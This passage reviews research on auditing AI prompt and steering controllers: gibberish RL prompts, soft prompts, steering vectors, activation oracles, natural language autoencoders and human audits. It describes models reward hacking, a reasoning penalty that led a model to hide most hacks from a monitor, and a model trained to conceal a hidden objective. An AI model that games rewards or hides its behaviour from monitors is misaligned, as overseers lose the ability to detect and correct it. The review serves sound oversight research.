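Prompts are easy to audit only if they are in ordinary language, and training a controller to maximize a reward doesn't ensure that they will be. In *RLPrompt* (2022), an early use of reinforcement learning to write prompts, Deng, Wang and colleagues built a controller by adding a small trainable network to a frozen language model. It picked a few prompt tokens one at a time. The prompts that worked best for classifying text and changing its style were often ungrammatical gibberish. When the researchers restricted the controller to fluent prompts, performance on style transfer fell.

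The gibberish prompts also worked on other language models, often with little loss in performance. Transfer is therefore weaker evidence of readability than it seems. It suggests that a prompt doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but models trained on similar text may respond to the same odd string.

*Evil Twins Are Not That Evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examined why prompts found by automated search work on six language models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected what the model wrote next. A small share of the earlier tokens had no effect and could be deleted, probably because the search had to fill a fixed number of places. Others were fillers that unrelated words could replace, and the rest were keywords loosely related to the output. Human experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens after seeing the output, so these prompts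 can be partly explained afterwards, but that is easier than predicting what a new prompt will produce.

Newer prompt writers mostly avoid gibberish because they start as fluent language models and revise whole sentences. GEPA's prompts often describe a reward hack explicitly, and deleting the description reduces the hacking. An important instruction can still be hard to spot among useless ones in a long prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* therefore also tests a program that removes segments one at a time to find shorter prompts that keep a high reward. This automates the removal test, and the segments that remain are more likely to matter.

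### A penalty on written reasoning

Text can stay fluent but become less informative if training puts pressure on what it mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. The figures for this run come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

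Over the run, terms related to hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so even a monitor that caught every mention would have missed more than a third of hacks by the end. In a comparable run without the pressure on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

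If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. The penalty would then have failed at its purpose as well as making the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

Only part of this applies to an adviser trained by reward. A model can work out a hack in its activations and carry it out without writing anything down, but an adviser acts only through its message, so any hack it passes on must leave some trace in the text. The adviser could still learn harmless-sounding words that set off the hack, and a penalty on explicit wording would encourage this. The phrase about a "grading script" that survived editing in one of GEPA's prompts shows that such words exist.

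The usual reward for an adviser depends only on the base model's answer, so it doesn't penalize frank advice. A developer who added a penalty whenever a monitor objected to a message would create pressure similar to that in Google's run. An adviser built on a reasoning model also writes reasoning before its advice, and that reasoning could become misleading in the way Google observed. The message is safer to audit than the reasoning because it is what the base model reads.

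### Soft prompts and their nearest words

The obvious way to read a soft prompt, replacing each vector with the word whose embedding is closest, can badly misrepresent what the prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness* (2022), Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues trained soft prompts to solve a task, with an added penalty that pulled the vectors towards a text they chose. The resulting prompts could solve their task while their nearest words described a different or even contradictory one. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the best soft prompt of the same length, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

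A soft prompt's translation into words can be misleading because each word is the nearest one to a whole region of vectors. The base model can respond differently to two vectors in the same region, even though both translate to the same word. Khashabi and colleagues showed that a sensible translation is therefore no evidence of what a soft prompt does. They produced the mismatch on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often it arises in ordinary training.

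Ramati, Gottesman and Geva had more success in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024). They took the internal representations that a soft prompt produces in one run of the model, inserted them into a second run, and had the model describe the task. The descriptions were often accurate, and they became more faithful as the soft prompt performed better on its task. An extended version of the method also revealed biased features that correlated with biased predictions.

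A description of the whole prompt doesn't show what each vector does. An operator can easily delete one of INTACT's 16 vectors, but can't know in advance which one to delete or whether the others will work without it.

### What it took to explain a steering vector

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* is the most thorough attempt to find out what reward-trained directions do. Vectors trained together at every layer depend on one another, which makes it hard to tell what any single one contributes. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained each layer's vector in a separate run, for a total of 60 runs across the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows the Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with randomly sampled tokens.

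| Change to Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| One vector, last layer | 29.4% |
| One vector, second-to-last layer | 36.9% |
| One vector, layer 16 | 40.1% |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9% |
| Training all the weights | 43.8% |

The last-layer vector was the easiest to explain because no later layer transforms it. The researchers first used the logit lens, which compares a vector with the stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. In Qwen, the best match was "To". On 1,000 problems, the vector increased token probabilities most for "To" at the start of the answer. When the researchers removed the vector and put "To" after each question instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

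In Llama, the same procedure led to "Step", but less clearly. The closest token had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the vector, compared with 0.37 in Qwen, where identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0. Vectors trained on a second dataset favoured the same opening words in both models, as the explanation would predict, which gives it modest further support.

The second-to-last vector passes through one more layer, and Sinii and colleagues added it at different points in that layer to see which parts mattered. In Qwen, skipping attention kept more than half of the gain, and adding the vector to the values of a single attention head restored the rest. That head's output is a weighted average with weights $a_j$ that sum to 1. If $u_j$ is its input from position $j$, $s$ is the vector and $W$ is the head's value matrix, then

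$$\sum_j a_j\,(u_j + s)\,W = \sum_j a_j u_j W + sW$$

The extra term $sW$ is the same wherever the head attends, so the vector's effect barely depends on attention. A vector trained at the point just after the attention part did at least as well, at 38.8%. The vector acts mainly through the feed-forward network. It again makes "To" more likely, along with newlines, the symbols that begin Python comments, and words such as "calculations" in place of "solution". The researchers suggest that this may keep the model from ending its answer too soon.

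Llama's second-to-last vector resisted this analysis. Skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the remainder.

The most effective vectors, which are in the middle of the network, are still unexplained. An early vector does not seem to turn into the later ones as it moves through the layers, since the changes it causes are nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. By the end of the Qwen model, the vectors from every layer but the last had similar effects on the final state, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's effect was quite different, at about 0.21. The middle vectors thus seem to produce a similar result, but nobody knows which computations produce it.

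This work took nine authors, dozens of training runs and a series of tests designed for each layer. Its clearest finding was that one vector mostly works like a single word, which anyone could have read immediately if it had been in a prompt. A controller that chose a new direction for every token would produce far too many vectors to study this way.

### Describing activations in words

Since late 2025, several groups have trained language models to do some of this reading. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built models that take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the program adds an activation vector $v$ to the oracle's own stream $h$, rescaled to the same length:

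$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive. Training one for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours of GPU time.

The oracle was then tested on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, the model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In another, Llama 3.3 70B follows a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. A third test used models trained on facts about invented people. Given only activations from a sentence with the person's name, oracles for open-weight models got about 14% of the facts right. The models answered over 80% correctly when asked directly.

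An experiment with differences between activations comes closest to auditing a direction controller, because a steering vector is also such a difference. Karvonen and colleagues subtracted a model's original activations from its activations after training on bad advice, then asked the oracle to describe the result. On average, an auditing program that used the oracle's answers identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance, and did about as well as an earlier method that needed tuning for each task.

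The oracles often give wrong answers without expressing doubt. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that their verbal confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Fine-tuning can also make an oracle fail to detect particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Because the formula rescales every vector, the oracle can't distinguish a strong push from a weak one in the same direction, so an auditor would have to get the strength from the controller's log.

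*Natural language autoencoders* need no questions or labelled answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a short description $z$, and the other tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. The first learns by reinforcement learning with the reward

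$$r = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. For three Claude models, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

That leaves 20% to 40% missing, which could easily hide a controller's effect, because a push one-tenth as long as the typical variation in the stream adds only about 1% to the variance. An auditor would do better to describe the push itself in words. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) did this with differences between models, and recovered the secret word for most of the word-game models it tested. But when it added and subtracted the activations of words, the descriptions mostly named the target word and rarely mentioned the subtracted one. If the same holds for steering vectors, an auditor might see what a controller encourages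 but miss what it suppresses.

Like RLPrompt's reward, this one doesn't require readable text. In early runs that skipped supervised training on written summaries, some descriptions became garbled even as reconstruction improved. With that training and a KL penalty, the descriptions stayed in English, and paraphrasing them or translating them into French did little harm to reconstruction. The descriptions still contain many false details. For instance, a description of text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens.

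Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the activation, as a shelf mark identifies a library book without revealing anything about its plot. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training scores each description against one activation, not a set of candidates, so a description needn't rule out other accounts.

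Some evidence goes beyond reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write a couplet that would normally end in "rabbit". They edited the description of the model's activations to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested for information that a model has but doesn't report, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. For almost every way of asking, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay.

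These systems can therefore give an auditor a useful first guess about a direction, but none of these studies appears to have tested them on a vector that a controller learned from reward.

### Whether feature labels predict the effect of steering

An auditor needs to know what a feature does when a controller adds it, but the feature's label describes the text that activates it. Šekrst and Geld point out that people usually grade a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active. A label can pass that check by describing something that tends to occur alongside the feature's real function.

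*SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores features separately as *input features*, which respond to a recognisable pattern in the text, and as *output features*, which have an understandable effect on what the model writes. Few features scored highly on both. When the researchers discarded features with low output scores, steering worked two to three times as well and became competitive with supervised methods.

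A feature controller's log can be readable but misleading. An entry such as "comparisons between two quantities" may be accurate about when the feature is normally active but wrong about the effect of adding it. This may be one reason single features did so badly on AxBench, and why the labels in Cho and colleagues' bus-passenger problem didn't explain the result.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), wrote feature labels based on the tokens that become more likely when a feature is strengthened. These labels predicted the effects of steering better than ordinary labels did, and combining the two sources worked best overall. A controller's log could include both labels for each feature.

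The strongest check is to change a feature and see whether the model behaves as the label predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe an earlier experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suppressed a feature for Texas and put in one for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Such experiments take a lot of human effort to prepare for each prompt, so they are better suited to checking a few important log entries than a full log.

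Blocking a dictionary entry is an easy way to remove it, but the controller may not work well without it, as Ferrao and colleagues found with adapters that could not steer style features.

### Evidence from human auditors

The best-known study with human auditors examined a trained model, not a controller. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three teams identified the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and it failed to identify the objective.

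Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a similar model, using AI agents as auditors. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders trained on the same general text didn't reliably help. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer. Descriptions from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, but those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes.

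No published study appears to have given people a controller's log and measured how well they could describe, predict or remove what it did. The nearest evidence comes from *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, for which two people labelled responses, prompts and reasoning texts. They agreed with each other on 93% of labels, and the AI judges agreed with them on 88%. But the labellers worked from written definitions of each hack. Anyone auditing a new controller would have to discover what was wrong, as the teams that audited the model with a hidden objective did.
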